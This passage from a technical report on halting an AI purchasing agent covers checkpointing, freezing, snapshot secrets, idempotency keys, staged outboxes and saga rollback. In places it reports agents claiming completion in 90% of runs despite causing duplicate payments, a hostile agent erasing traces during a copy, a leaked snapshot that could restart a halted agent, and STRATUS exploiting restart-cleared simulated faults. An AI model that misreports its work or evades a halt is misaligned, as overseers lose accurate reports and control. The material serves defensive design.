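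LangGraph, Cline and E2B complement each other in a halt, though none of them saves the state of the bank. LangGraph and Cline save as the agent works, so their latest checkpoints survive even a hard stop. E2B preserves more, but only if somebody takes a snapshot before the sandbox disappears. All three can miss pending messages. Zhang's runtime includes message queues and the model's pending actions in its checkpoints, but omits background tasks that are still active.

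### Copies that fit together

Separate copies can be accurate and still contradict each other. Suppose the company splits its purchasing agent into two programs, a reader that approves invoices and a payer that pays them. At 10:00:00 the controller saves the reader's state, in which invoice 17 awaits approval. One second later the reader approves the invoice and sends a payment request, which the payer receives at 10:00:02. The controller saves the payer's state at 10:00:03. The payer's copy includes a request that the reader had not yet sent when its own copy was saved. If somebody restarts both programs from these copies, the reader will approve invoice 17 again and send another request.

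A set of saved states is a consistent cut if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. A message can be recorded as sent but not yet received, as when the controller saves the reader after it sends the request to pay invoice 17 and saves the payer before the request arrives. The controller then has to save the request as well, or nobody will pay the invoice.

In 1985 K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published an algorithm that finds a consistent cut while the programs keep running. It needs no synchronised clocks, but it assumes that messages on each connection arrive in the order they were sent. One program starts by saving its own state and then sends a special message, called a marker, on every outgoing connection before it sends anything else. When another program receives its first marker, it saves its own state immediately and sends markers in turn. On each of its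 other incoming connections, it also records the messages that arrive after it has saved its state and before that connection's marker, because those messages were in transit.

In the example, the reader saves its state at 10:00:00 and sends a marker. It sends the request for invoice 17 a second later, so the request arrives after the marker, when the payer has already saved its state. Neither saved state contains the request, and after a restart the reader sends it once. If the payer starts the procedure instead, the request may arrive after the payer has saved its state but before the reader's marker. The payer then records the request as a message in transit.

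The algorithm works only among programs that handle markers, and a bank's systems will not. Because a halt stops the agent anyway, the controller can use a simpler method, which is to hold everything still and copy it. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a runtime that lets agents undo mistakes. Planarian blocks new tool calls and waits for those in progress to finish. It then freezes the sandbox, saves its processes and files, and records its position in the sequence of calls to remote services before letting the sandbox run again. If any of these copies fails, Planarian rejects the checkpoint. A halt controller would keep the sandbox frozen after copying it.

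Planarian cannot freeze a remote service, so it assumes that nobody else changes the agent's data there. An employee who pays a bill by hand from the same bank account would break that assumption. Waiting for calls to finish is also risky, because an unresponsive bank could delay the halt indefinitely. The controller needs a time limit, after which it records the payment's outcome as unknown and saves the rest of the state.

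### Files and memory in milliseconds

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of joint copy much faster. The sandbox is designed for agents that try many solutions to a coding problem and often return to an earlier point. In recorded runs of such agents, an average step changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox avoids copying unchanged data.

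DeltaBox's file system consists of layers. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox makes the current top layer read-only and adds an empty one above it, which receives all later changes. To save the agent's memory, it duplicates the agent's process with the operating system's fork function and freezes the duplicate. The two processes share the same memory until one of them changes something, so DeltaBox has little to copy at first. It takes the checkpoint after the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next reply, so no file is half-written and the saved files match the saved memory.

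Dong and colleagues measured checkpoint and restore times by replaying recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks. They ran the tests in a virtual machine with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, on a 96-core server with solid-state storage. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average and a restore 1.86 milliseconds. If the frozen duplicate was no longer available, restoring from a saved image took 9.29 milliseconds. On the same workload, their own installation of E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Another setup, which restored the files, restarted the agent and repeated its recorded commands, took 14.2 seconds.

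The 10.83 milliseconds cover the frozen duplicate, which is held in memory and would not survive a power cut. DeltaBox writes the durable image in the background, and a halt controller would have to wait for it before cutting the power or destroying the virtual machine. Writing a durable image took about 349 milliseconds in a comparison setup that used the same Linux tool for saving processes. This is still short, but it is a better guide to the delay in a halt.

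DeltaBox also does not cover files outside the project folder it manages, or the separate program that holds the agent's connections to the model. It does not reverse remote effects, so a payment already made would stand.

### When process memory can be left behind

A controller does not need to save process memory if everything the agent needs is also stored elsewhere. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out exact conditions for this. The system lets many agents share a machine with too little memory for all of them by removing idle sandboxes and rebuilding them later. It removes a sandbox only at an action boundary, when the outcome of one action has been recorded and the next has not begun.

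TenonAgent removes a sandbox only if it meets four conditions:

- A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the progress of the task.
- Each action runs as a fresh process, so that no later action depends on a program, network connection or command session that an earlier one left open.
- All files that later actions need are in designated folders.
- The last action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the outcome.

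A purchasing agent can meet these conditions if it runs a short script for each payment, but not if it keeps a browser logged in to the bank's website, because the login exists only in the running browser.

TenonAgent first blocks new actions and checks the conditions. It then copies the designated files to durable storage and saves a recovery record that links the files to the task and to the software environment needed to rebuild the sandbox. It destroys the sandbox only after these steps, and keeps it if a condition does not hold or a copy fails.

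This order also suits a halt, with two changes. A sandbox that fails the check cannot go on running, so the controller has to keep it frozen until the controller has saved its memory or somebody has decided to discard the memory. If the halt follows a suspected attack, the controller should save process memory even when all four conditions hold, because destroying the sandbox would also destroy evidence.

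### Saving running programs and GPUs

Where process memory does matter, the usual Linux tool is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), which both Planarian and DeltaBox rely on. According to *XMPIaaS* (2026), CRIU freezes a process and writes its memory, processor registers and list of open files to disk. It can also save pipes between programs and TCP network connections, but it needs a plugin for each type of hardware device to save that device's state.

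CRIU takes much longer to save large processes than DeltaBox takes to save small increments. *CXLResume* (2026) measured CRIU's combined save and restore time for two in-memory programs. With 6 GiB (about 6.4 GB) of data, Redis took 15.0 seconds and Memcached took 19.8. These are a competitor's baseline figures, since the paper proposes a faster alternative to CRIU, but they agree with *Seamless Transitions* (2025), a review that considers CRIU suitable when time is not the main concern.

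*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) extends CRIU to GPUs. On Nvidia hardware, its plugin blocks new GPU work, waits for current operations to finish and copies the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory. CRIU then saves it with the rest of the process. In one test, a training run of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, used 54 GB of GPU memory. Saving it took 77.4 seconds on an H100 GPU and 146.4 seconds on an older A100, in servers with different processors and amounts of main memory. Both servers wrote to hard disks, which accounts for much of the delay. Writing to storage took 47 of the 77 seconds on the H100 server.

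As an illustration, assume a server with eight H100 GPUs of 80 GB each and storage that accepts 10 GB a second:

640 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 64 seconds

The purchasing agent cannot pay any more invoices during that minute because the gateway is already closed. Saving the agent's six-megabyte conversation at the same speed would take less than a millisecond. If 400 GB of the GPU memory held parameters that are also on disk, the controller could skip them and save the remaining 240 GB in 24 seconds. If the storage were as slow as in the H100 test and the time scaled proportionally, the full copy would take about 15 minutes.

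The calculation covers only the writing. CRIUgpu also needs enough main memory to hold the copy, and its H100 test server had 256 GB. CRIUgpu works on one machine at a time, and restoring requires the same number and type of GPUs. *Foundry* (2026) reported in April that Nvidia's own driver could not save memory shared between processes, so it could not directly save a model distributed over several GPUs. Large models often run this way, which is another reason not to rely on a GPU snapshot during a halt.

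Saving only the changes would help. In *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that doing so cut GPU checkpoint size by 86.6% and checkpoint time by 43.8%. If both percentages held for the server in the illustration, it would write 86 GB instead of 640 GB, but the time would fall only from 64 seconds to 36. CRIU cannot yet save only the changes to GPU contents. In an October conference talk, *Enabling Incremental Checkpointing for GPU Workloads*, Stoyanov (2026) explained that once those contents are in main memory, every page looks modified, so CRIU cannot identify the real changes.

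*PhoenixOS* (2024) copies GPU memory while the GPU keeps working, which makes regular checkpoints less disruptive. This is of little use during a halt, when the work should stop, but a controller that can fall back on a checkpoint from ten minutes earlier may not need to copy GPU memory at that point.

### Freezing before copying

A program that keeps running while it is copied can change data before or after the copying tool reads it. The saved ledger might then list an invoice as open while the saved memory has it as paid. A hostile agent could also delete traces of its actions during the copy. The controller should therefore freeze all the agent's processes before copying them. Freezing them one at a time lets a sub-agent alter files in the meantime, but Linux can freeze the whole group with one command, as Planarian does.

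Tools for moving live services between machines often copy most of the memory while the program is still running and freeze it only to copy the last changes, which keeps the interruption short for users. In a halt the program is not going to continue, so a shorter freeze gains little, and delaying the freeze to copy memory first leaves the agent running for longer.

GPUs complicate this order. Nvidia's checkpoint tool can block GPU work only while the process is able to run, so if the process is already frozen, the tool waits until it resumes. CRIUgpu handles this by unfreezing the process and suspending it by another method, which means a frozen agent may run briefly. By default, CRIUgpu also gives current GPU operations ten seconds to finish, and if they do not, it tries to return every process to its original state. That is sensible for a routine backup, but in a halt it would resume the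 agent. The outside block on the agent's actions must therefore stay in place until the copy is complete, and the controller must treat such a timeout as a failed save, not as permission to continue.

The container's saved files also have to match its frozen processes. *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) combines CRIU with Nvidia's GPU tool so that new copies of a model server can start faster. According to Nvidia, the system saves the processes first, then saves the server's file changes, including deletions, and keeps the two together. A halt controller can use the same order if it keeps the processes frozen until it has saved the files.

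### Secrets in the snapshot

A snapshot of process memory contains whatever the programs were using, including passwords, access tokens and customers' bank details, so anyone who steals it can get these without breaking into the agent. Revoking the agent's credentials before taking the snapshot makes many of those secrets unusable, but credentials that belong to other people still work, such as those of the Hugging Face users that OpenAI's agents collected in July.

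Snapshots can also last a long time. Wu and colleagues note that E2B keeps them until somebody deletes them, and that one snapshot can start any number of new sandboxes. LangGraph and Cline also set no default limit on how long they keep checkpoints. Anyone with access to a full snapshot may therefore be able to read the agent's secrets and start a second copy of the halted agent.

Zhang's runtime reduces the risk by storing the full text of its task records only if the operator chooses to, but it does not encrypt stored data. A halt controller should encrypt each snapshot with a key that the agent never held, store it where the agent's accounts have no access, and set a deletion date that an investigator can postpone. Removing secrets from the only copy would be a mistake, because a stolen password in memory may explain the incident. Any alteration would also change the snapshot's hash,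 the digital fingerprint that a signed halt record can include. It is safer to tightly restrict access to the original and give engineers who only need to resume the work a smaller copy without the secrets.

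## Interrupting an action at a safe point

Even a complete snapshot of the purchasing agent does not resolve a payment that was under way when the halt began. Depending on how far the payment has got, the halt controller may be able to cancel it, or may have to wait for the bank's reply or make enquiries.

### The life of an action

An action can pass through six stages. The model proposes it, and the harness records it in a log. It may then be staged, which means it waits in a queue outside the agent. The gateway sends it to another system, which commits it by making its effect durable or visible to others, then acknowledges it with a reply. The table shows these stages for a payment of 4,000 euros for invoice 17.

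| Stage | State of the payment | What the halt should do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has asked to pay the invoice. | Refuse the request. |
| Recorded | The log contains the payee, the amount and a unique key, but nothing has left the agent. | Mark the entry as cancelled. |
| Staged | The payment instruction is waiting in the gateway's queue. | Keep it there, or delete it if the payment is unwanted. |
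| Sent | The instruction has left the gateway and no reply has arrived. | Do not send it again. Ask the bank, and record the outcome as unknown until the answer is clear. |
| Committed | The bank has made the payment, but its reply is still on the way. | Record the reply when it comes. If none comes, treat the payment as sent. |
| Acknowledged | The reply has arrived with the bank's reference number. | Save the number, mark the invoice as paid in the ledger, and stop. |

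Cancelling a payment before its commit point prevents any effect on the outside world. After that point, only a further action, such as a refund, can offset it. The commit point occurs inside the bank's computers, where the controller cannot observe it. Until the bank replies, the controller therefore cannot distinguish a payment the bank has made from one that never arrived.

The safest place to stop is an action boundary, between one recorded outcome and the next action. With the gateway closed, the controller can wait briefly for the current action to reach one. If an agent is making four payments in parallel, all four have to reach a boundary. A single instruction can also have several commit points. If the agent sends the bank a file of twenty invoices and the connection fails, the bank may have paid ten of them, and the controller then has to resolve the outcomes of all twenty.

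Many harnesses have no queue, so a proposed payment can be sent within milliseconds. A safer gateway checks for a halt immediately before sending a payment, and logs the payment as "sending" before the instruction leaves. After a crash, a payment still logged as "staged" cannot have left the gateway, but one logged as "sending" may have.

### When no reply comes

Suppose the gateway sends the instruction for invoice 17 and has received nothing after thirty seconds. The instruction or the bank's reply may have been lost, or the instruction may be stuck in a queue and the bank will pay in five minutes. The agent gets the same timeout error in all three cases. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls them observation-equivalent, because neither the error nor any query made before the effect becomes visible can tell them apart. A more capable model would not help, since it would receive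 the same information.

An intent log, like the one Zhang's runtime writes before each call, at least shows which payments to investigate. If every payment must pass through the gateway, the log also rules out payments that nobody knows about. The log cannot contain the outcome of an unanswered request, so the next step is to ask the bank.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this query into a wrapper around an agent's tools. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper checks whether the intended result exists and returns true, false or unknown. The check has to cover the whole result, because an entry for invoice 17 might exist but have the wrong amount. The "unknown" answer is necessary because many services display new data only after a delay, so an empty list does not always mean that nothing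 happened.

A query works if the instruction or the reply was lost, provided the bank's list is up to date. It fails if the instruction is still on its way, and Li proves that no amount of checking can fix this. Suppose that whenever the first instruction is lost, an agent gets the invoice paid within a time *T* of the timeout, which it can do only by sending a second instruction. Let *λ* be the delay before a completed payment appears in the bank's list. If the first instruction is not lost but takes longer than *T* + *λ* to commit, the agent receives the same answers as if the instruction had been lost. It therefore sends the second instruction, and the bank pays twice.

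The problem disappears if the bank guarantees to execute or discard every instruction within *Δ* seconds of sending. The controller can then wait *Δ* plus the display delay *λ* before checking the payment list. If *Δ* is 120 seconds and *λ* is 60, an empty list three minutes after sending means that no payment was made and none will follow. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

The proof covers agents that must get the invoice paid. Halting does not require payment, so the controller can avoid a double payment by never sending a second instruction. In Li's tests, agents that did not repeat a slow request almost never caused a duplicate. But the controller still cannot guarantee that no payment will follow, and that guarantee is one of the requirements of a safe halt.

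Li tested nine current models in a sandbox of six simulated services, over 25,930 runs. When only the reply had been lost, the six strongest models repeated a completed action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still on its way, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a slow request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all had allowed for the service's display delay but not for the time the request might take.

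A misleading check can lead to more duplicate actions than having no check. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions that they could check but that had no protection against repetition, and 13% of those they could not check. When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in the simulation. Agents also did not detect the duplicates, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one.

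Software below the model can make matters worse, because many client libraries automatically repeat failed requests. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If such a library sits between the gateway and the bank, it could send a payment again after the halt has closed the gateway. The operator has to turn these retries off or make the halt cover them.

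### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The bank stores the key with the result of the payment. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying again. The sender can therefore repeat the instruction until it receives a reply, wherever the original got stuck. Li proves that this yields exactly one payment, as long as the service executes each key at most once.

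The test results are consistent with the proof. When Li changed the sandbox so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In runs with slow requests, agents repeated requests under their original keys 432 times with no duplicates. In the only two cases where an agent made up a new key for the repeat, the action happened twice.

Keys also did better than waiting. In a test where requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to commit, waiting up to an hour before checking achieved exactly-once success in 84% of runs. Keys that software attached automatically achieved it in 94%, and runs took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes instead of 50. Li chose the range of delays, and a real bank's delays might be much more predictable.

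The key must be in the intent log before the first attempt. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time period. If a controller recalculated the key after an hour-long halt, the time period might have changed, and the bank would then treat the repeat as a new payment. The controller avoids this by reading the stored key from the log.

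Repeating a request under its key resolves the uncertainty by ensuring that the payment is made, which is wrong if the accountant ordered the halt because the invoice is fraudulent. If the original request was lost, the repeat would make the fraudulent payment for the first time. The controller needs a way to look up the payment by its key or to cancel it.

Some services might allow a workaround. Like the payment processor Stripe, Li's simulated billing service rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. A controller could therefore send a one-cent payment to the company's own account under the original key. If the service accepted it, the key would be used up and the fraudulent payment could no longer go through. A rejection would mean that the fraudulent request had already arrived. This follows from the rule, but Li did not test it, and a cancel function would be better.

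If a bank doesn't accept keys, a query before each repeat gives only partial protection, because the original payment can commit between the query and the repeat. If the bank also has no reliable query and doesn't guarantee a time limit, the outcome stays unknown until somebody at the bank finds out. A payment can be duplicated even when an ordinary success message comes back, because some networks deliver the same request twice. In Li's tests of this fault, the strongest models caused duplicates in 74% of runs. No error appeared, so only a key sent with the first request could have prevented them.

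### Which actions are worth catching

How much effort should go into interrupting an action during a halt depends on whether the action can be undone later. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing in the outside world. | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly. | Creating a file, which one can delete | Usually small |
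| Compensable | No exact reversal exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable. | Booking a ticket, which one can cancel for a fee | Always more than zero |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much. | Deleting data that has no backup | Full correction is impossible |

"Idempotent" is an unfortunate name for the first class. The word normally describes an action that has the same effect however often it is repeated, as with an idempotency key. Marking invoice 17 as paid is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the ledger.

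Zhai and colleagues argue that these classes limit what any agent can correct, however good its planning. Once a payment has settled, a better model cannot reverse it. Only changing the tools or postponing irreversible actions can reduce the harm. During a halt, the controller can therefore interrupt a read at any moment and usually let a reversible change finish, but it should concentrate on stopping compensable and irreversible actions before they leave the gateway.

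The class of an action can depend on its content or recipient. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats email as irreversible. A correction is enough if the purchasing agent gave a supplier the wrong payment date, but not if it sent out customers' bank details. Likewise, an honest supplier will return a mistaken payment, but a fraudster will not. An operator who has to assign one class to a whole tool should assume the worst plausible use.

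### Cordon

The main idea of *Cordon*, a runtime by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), is to postpone risky actions. It treats a whole task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar unit, which commits only if the task meets its conditions.

Cordon intercepts each tool call after the model specifies it and before the tool runs. Changes to local files go into shadow state, a separate view of the files that belongs to the transaction. The agent can read its changes there, while the real files stay unchanged. External effects go into an outbox, a list of actions that are ready but not yet sent. Each entry includes the destination, content, applicable permissions and an idempotency key. If the purchasing agent changes its ledger and tries to email a supplier, the ledger change goes into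 shadow state and the email waits in the outbox.

Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that investigates a software failure. The agent reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to a team channel. Each step is normal, but together they may leak the key. A check on the final message could miss the leak if the summary had reworded or encoded the key, but Cordon can trace the message back to the log.

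At the end of the task, Cordon validates all of this together. If validation succeeds, it moves the shadow changes into the real files and releases the approved external effects. Otherwise, it aborts, which discards the changes and cancels the effects. The commit rule is:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*T* is the transaction, *E* its external effects, *W* its local writes and *D* its local deletions. *C*ₜ stands for three constraints at time *t*: what the user wants, what the agent is authorized to do, and the system's policy. A transaction may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, all its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local writes and deletions.

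Cordon is designed to contain harmful tasks, but this rule would also suit a halt. Each transaction must meet the constraints in force when it commits, not those in force when the task began. An operator can therefore invalidate every open transaction by withdrawing the agent's authority. Nothing in the outbox is sent, the real files stay unchanged, and no payments have to be reversed.

A halt is harder to handle once the commit has started. Cordon first writes a manifest, a list of the file changes and external effects it is about to carry out. If a crash interrupts the commit, Cordon compares the files with the manifest and either completes the changes or rolls them back. Effects that had not left the outbox stay there. Cordon resends an effect that may have left only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records what it knows and leaves the case for an audit or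 a compensating action. The problem of the unanswered request remains, but only for the few effects that were leaving when the commit was interrupted.

### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues designed 45 risky workflows, such as writing to sensitive files, sending out secrets and deleting large numbers of files. Without protection, an agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Defences adapted from existing approaches stopped 14 before they took effect, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before commit.

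Cordon's designers also created these tests, and built them around the kind of risk Cordon looks for, which emerges only from several steps together. The competing defences were their own adaptations of general approaches, not the original products. The result shows that checking a whole task can catch things that checking single calls misses, but it provides little evidence of how often Cordon would succeed against attacks devised by others.

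They tested rollback separately, with five scripted tasks in which an agent makes a bad change. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly afterwards in all 15 trials. A trial took about 179 milliseconds, including the failed step and the check that followed. The strongest comparison method, which used two Git version-control commands to reset the files and delete new ones, passed 12 of 15 checks and failed where the bad step had changed file permissions. These figures cover only local files, and none of the trials stopped the agent while the outbox was releasing effects.

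### The cost of holding actions back

Staging delays useful work. When a person had to approve the staged actions in the 45 workflows and approved all of them, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, about 23% longer. A manager who is in a meeting would take far longer to respond. The delay is the main drawback, since Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on two sets of harmless tasks.

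Some tasks need the reply to an action before they can continue. The purchasing agent cannot enter the bank's reference number in the ledger while the payment is waiting in an outbox. Atomix, the runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues, gives the agent a placeholder reply that the action is queued. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, and holds only the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

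A placeholder is enough for an email, but it does not contain a reference number, so the company can end one transaction with the payment and begin another for the ledger entry. Smaller transactions keep work moving, but more effects will be final when a halt arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest grouping only the effects that must succeed or fail together.

An outbox also depends on correct labels. In tests with a real email destination, Atomix released none of 500 messages that it should have held back. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails, it released 300 of 500. Even with correct labels, the runtime cannot make two irreversible actions happen together across ordinary services. If a transaction contains a payment and an email, the runtime has to release one before the other, and a halt can fall between them. If the payment went first, the log has to show that it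 was sent and the email was not.

An operator could avoid these problems by forbidding any action that can't be undone. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *POLAR*. Before each change, their software looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is too low. They tried six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, mostly with weaker models. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest airline score without the rule, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop's tasks when the rule was applied. These scores measure whether the agent did its job, not how much harm the rule prevented, but they suggest that a blanket ban would block a lot of legitimate work.

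Some tools offer no way to stage an effect. A plugin may not show what it will change, or may save a form and submit it in one step. Cordon either blocks such a tool or records that it cannot undo the action. If the purchasing agent has to use such a tool, the company can limit it to one payment at a time, so that a halt leaves at most one outcome to investigate.

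## Rolling back work that was already done

Once the halt controller has established which actions took effect, the company may want to undo some of them. Engineers call this rollback, a word they use for three operations. The first, rollback in the strict sense, replaces an agent's files and memory with an earlier checkpoint. The second undoes the completed steps of a half-finished workflow. The third, compensation, takes a new action, such as refunding a payment, to offset an effect that can't be erased.

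Restoring an agent's files doesn't undo its actions outside the machine, and confusing the two can do damage. Suppose a purchasing agent pays invoice 17 at 10:00 and marks it as paid, and an accountant then restores the agent's files from a 9:00 checkpoint. The ledger lists the invoice as unpaid again, but the supplier still has the 4,000 euros. The restored files look consistent, and the restore has erased the only correct record of the payment on the agent's machine.

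### Sagas

A database normally undoes a failed transaction by discarding its changes. This works because nobody else could use the changes before the transaction finished, but a task that runs for hours would keep other users waiting. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. Each takes effect without waiting for the rest, and each has a matching compensation, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If the task fails or somebody stops it after step *j*, the full sequence is:

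*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* recommends the same approach for cloud software, where one task often involves several independent services.

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, described sagas formally through dependencies between transactions. One dependency prevents a transaction from starting until another has committed. Another requires a transaction to commit if a different one aborts. For the purchasing agent, a refund cannot start until the payment has gone through, and it must succeed once the company has abandoned the task.

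To follow the rule about starting, the controller can compensate for a payment only once it knows the payment's outcome. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes the failure this prevents, in which a step times out, the system compensates for it, and the step then succeeds late, so that a charge arrives after its refund. Even with this precaution, no company can guarantee that a refund will succeed, because that depends on the bank and the supplier.

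Suppose invoice 17 duplicates a bill the company paid last week, so the accountant halts the agent just after it has emailed the supplier. The table shows the saga.

| Step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: enter the invoice as open | *C*₁: add an entry that cancels it | Both entries |
| *T*₂: reserve 4,000 euros in the budget | *C*₂: release the reservation | Any purchase that the company postponed for lack of funds |
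| *T*₃: pay the supplier | *C*₃: obtain a refund | Two transfers, a fee and a delay |
| *T*₄: mark the invoice as paid | *C*₄: mark it as awaiting a refund | A record of both changes |
| *T*₅: email a confirmation | *C*₅: email a correction | A supplier who has read the first email |

If the bank charges 15 euros and the refund takes five days, the company loses the fee and the use of its 4,000 euros in the meantime. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a catalogue of methods for connecting business software, notes that reversing a bank transfer restores the balance but leaves two transfers on record. The correction email doesn't erase the first one, which may already have led the supplier to send a delivery.

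Undoing steps in strict reverse order is not always best. Microsoft's *compensating transaction* pattern allows a different order and lets some steps run in parallel. Here, the company could request the refund and send the correction at the same time. The budget reservation should stay in place until the refund arrives, or another department could spend 4,000 euros that the company does not yet have.

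### Two versions for language-model agents

Research on AI agents has paid little attention to undoing their work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions in *Always-On Agents*. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it, and called rollback "the rarest capability". They present the collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, so it cannot show how many commercial products support rollback. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that evidence on practices such as rollback came mainly from code repositories and test environments, and listed only one study of agent applications in production.

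*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to tasks that several language-model agents share. In its main example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. Once the user approves the plan, the system books a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and the return flight. Each booking has a cancellation as its compensation. If a booking fails, the system cancels the bookings that depend on it, replans that part of the trip and asks the user to approve the new version.

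SagaLLM stores three kinds of information outside the model. Application state describes the bookings. Operation state records each action, its result, the action that would undo it and the model's reasons. Dependency state records which steps rely on others and under what conditions, so a cancelled train need not affect an unrelated hotel. Separate validation agents check plans against the constraints, and each has only a short text to consider.

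In March 2025 Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and GPT-o1 on four planning problems. Two were scheduling problems, and in the other two the circumstances changed partway through. In one of these, friends have to collect clothes and a gift and reach a wedding by 3:00 pm, but at 1:00 pm an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver, Pat, leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that loses track of completed actions in this way could also request a refund for a payment that never happened.

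SagaLLM avoids this by keeping a fixed log of past actions and recalculating only what the disruption affects. If a journey of length *T* has lasted *E* minutes when travel times increase by a factor *M*, its new length is:

*E* + *M* × (*T* − *E*)

Pat's drive from the airport to the wedding normally takes 40 minutes. If travel times triple after he has driven for ten minutes, the whole journey takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. GPT-o1 worked out the same arrival time without SagaLLM and produced a plan that met the deadline. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and Geng's claim that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, though they criticise GPT-o1 for not checking whether Pat had already passed the accident. They report individual schedules rather than success rates over many runs, and the compensations in these tests changed plans, not real bookings.

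Kang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of SagaLLM's list of compensations alongside POLAR, on the same simulated customer service tasks. With the adaptation, average scores rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and business and fell in the other 11. The adaptation was not a validated copy of SagaLLM, but the result gives little reason to expect such a list to improve an agent's performance.

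There is stronger experimental evidence for undoing changes inside a computer system. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects faults, another diagnoses them and a third carries out repairs. An undo agent reverses a repair that makes things worse. STRATUS measures the severity of a state *s* as:

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

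|*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₃ set how much each counts. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes, and otherwise it undoes them all.

STRATUS puts each change on a stack together with the earlier state of the affected object, and the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. The system rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, if the repair agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

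Chen and colleagues prove that a completed repair never leaves severity above its starting level. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else changes the system meanwhile. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a system interacts with the outside world, so the guarantee would not cover the purchasing agent's bank.

With GPT-4o as its model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a test suite of simulated cloud failures. The next-best agent solved six. STRATUS solved two when limited to one attempt per problem, and three when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts. Thirteen problems are a small sample and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the STRATUS runs differed only in recovery method, so they are useful evidence that failed repairs interfere with later ones.

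STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second suite, ITBench. In eight ITBench problems, however, it exploited simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, a method that would fail against a lasting misconfiguration. Its persistence also made it slow. It took an average of 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the next-best agent.

### Who runs the compensations after a halt

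SagaLLM and STRATUS undo work while their own software is still running. After a halt, the purchasing agent has no credentials, so a separate recovery program or a person has to request the refund. The recovery program needs its own limited access to the bank, and it should be the only program changing the affected records, as STRATUS assumes.

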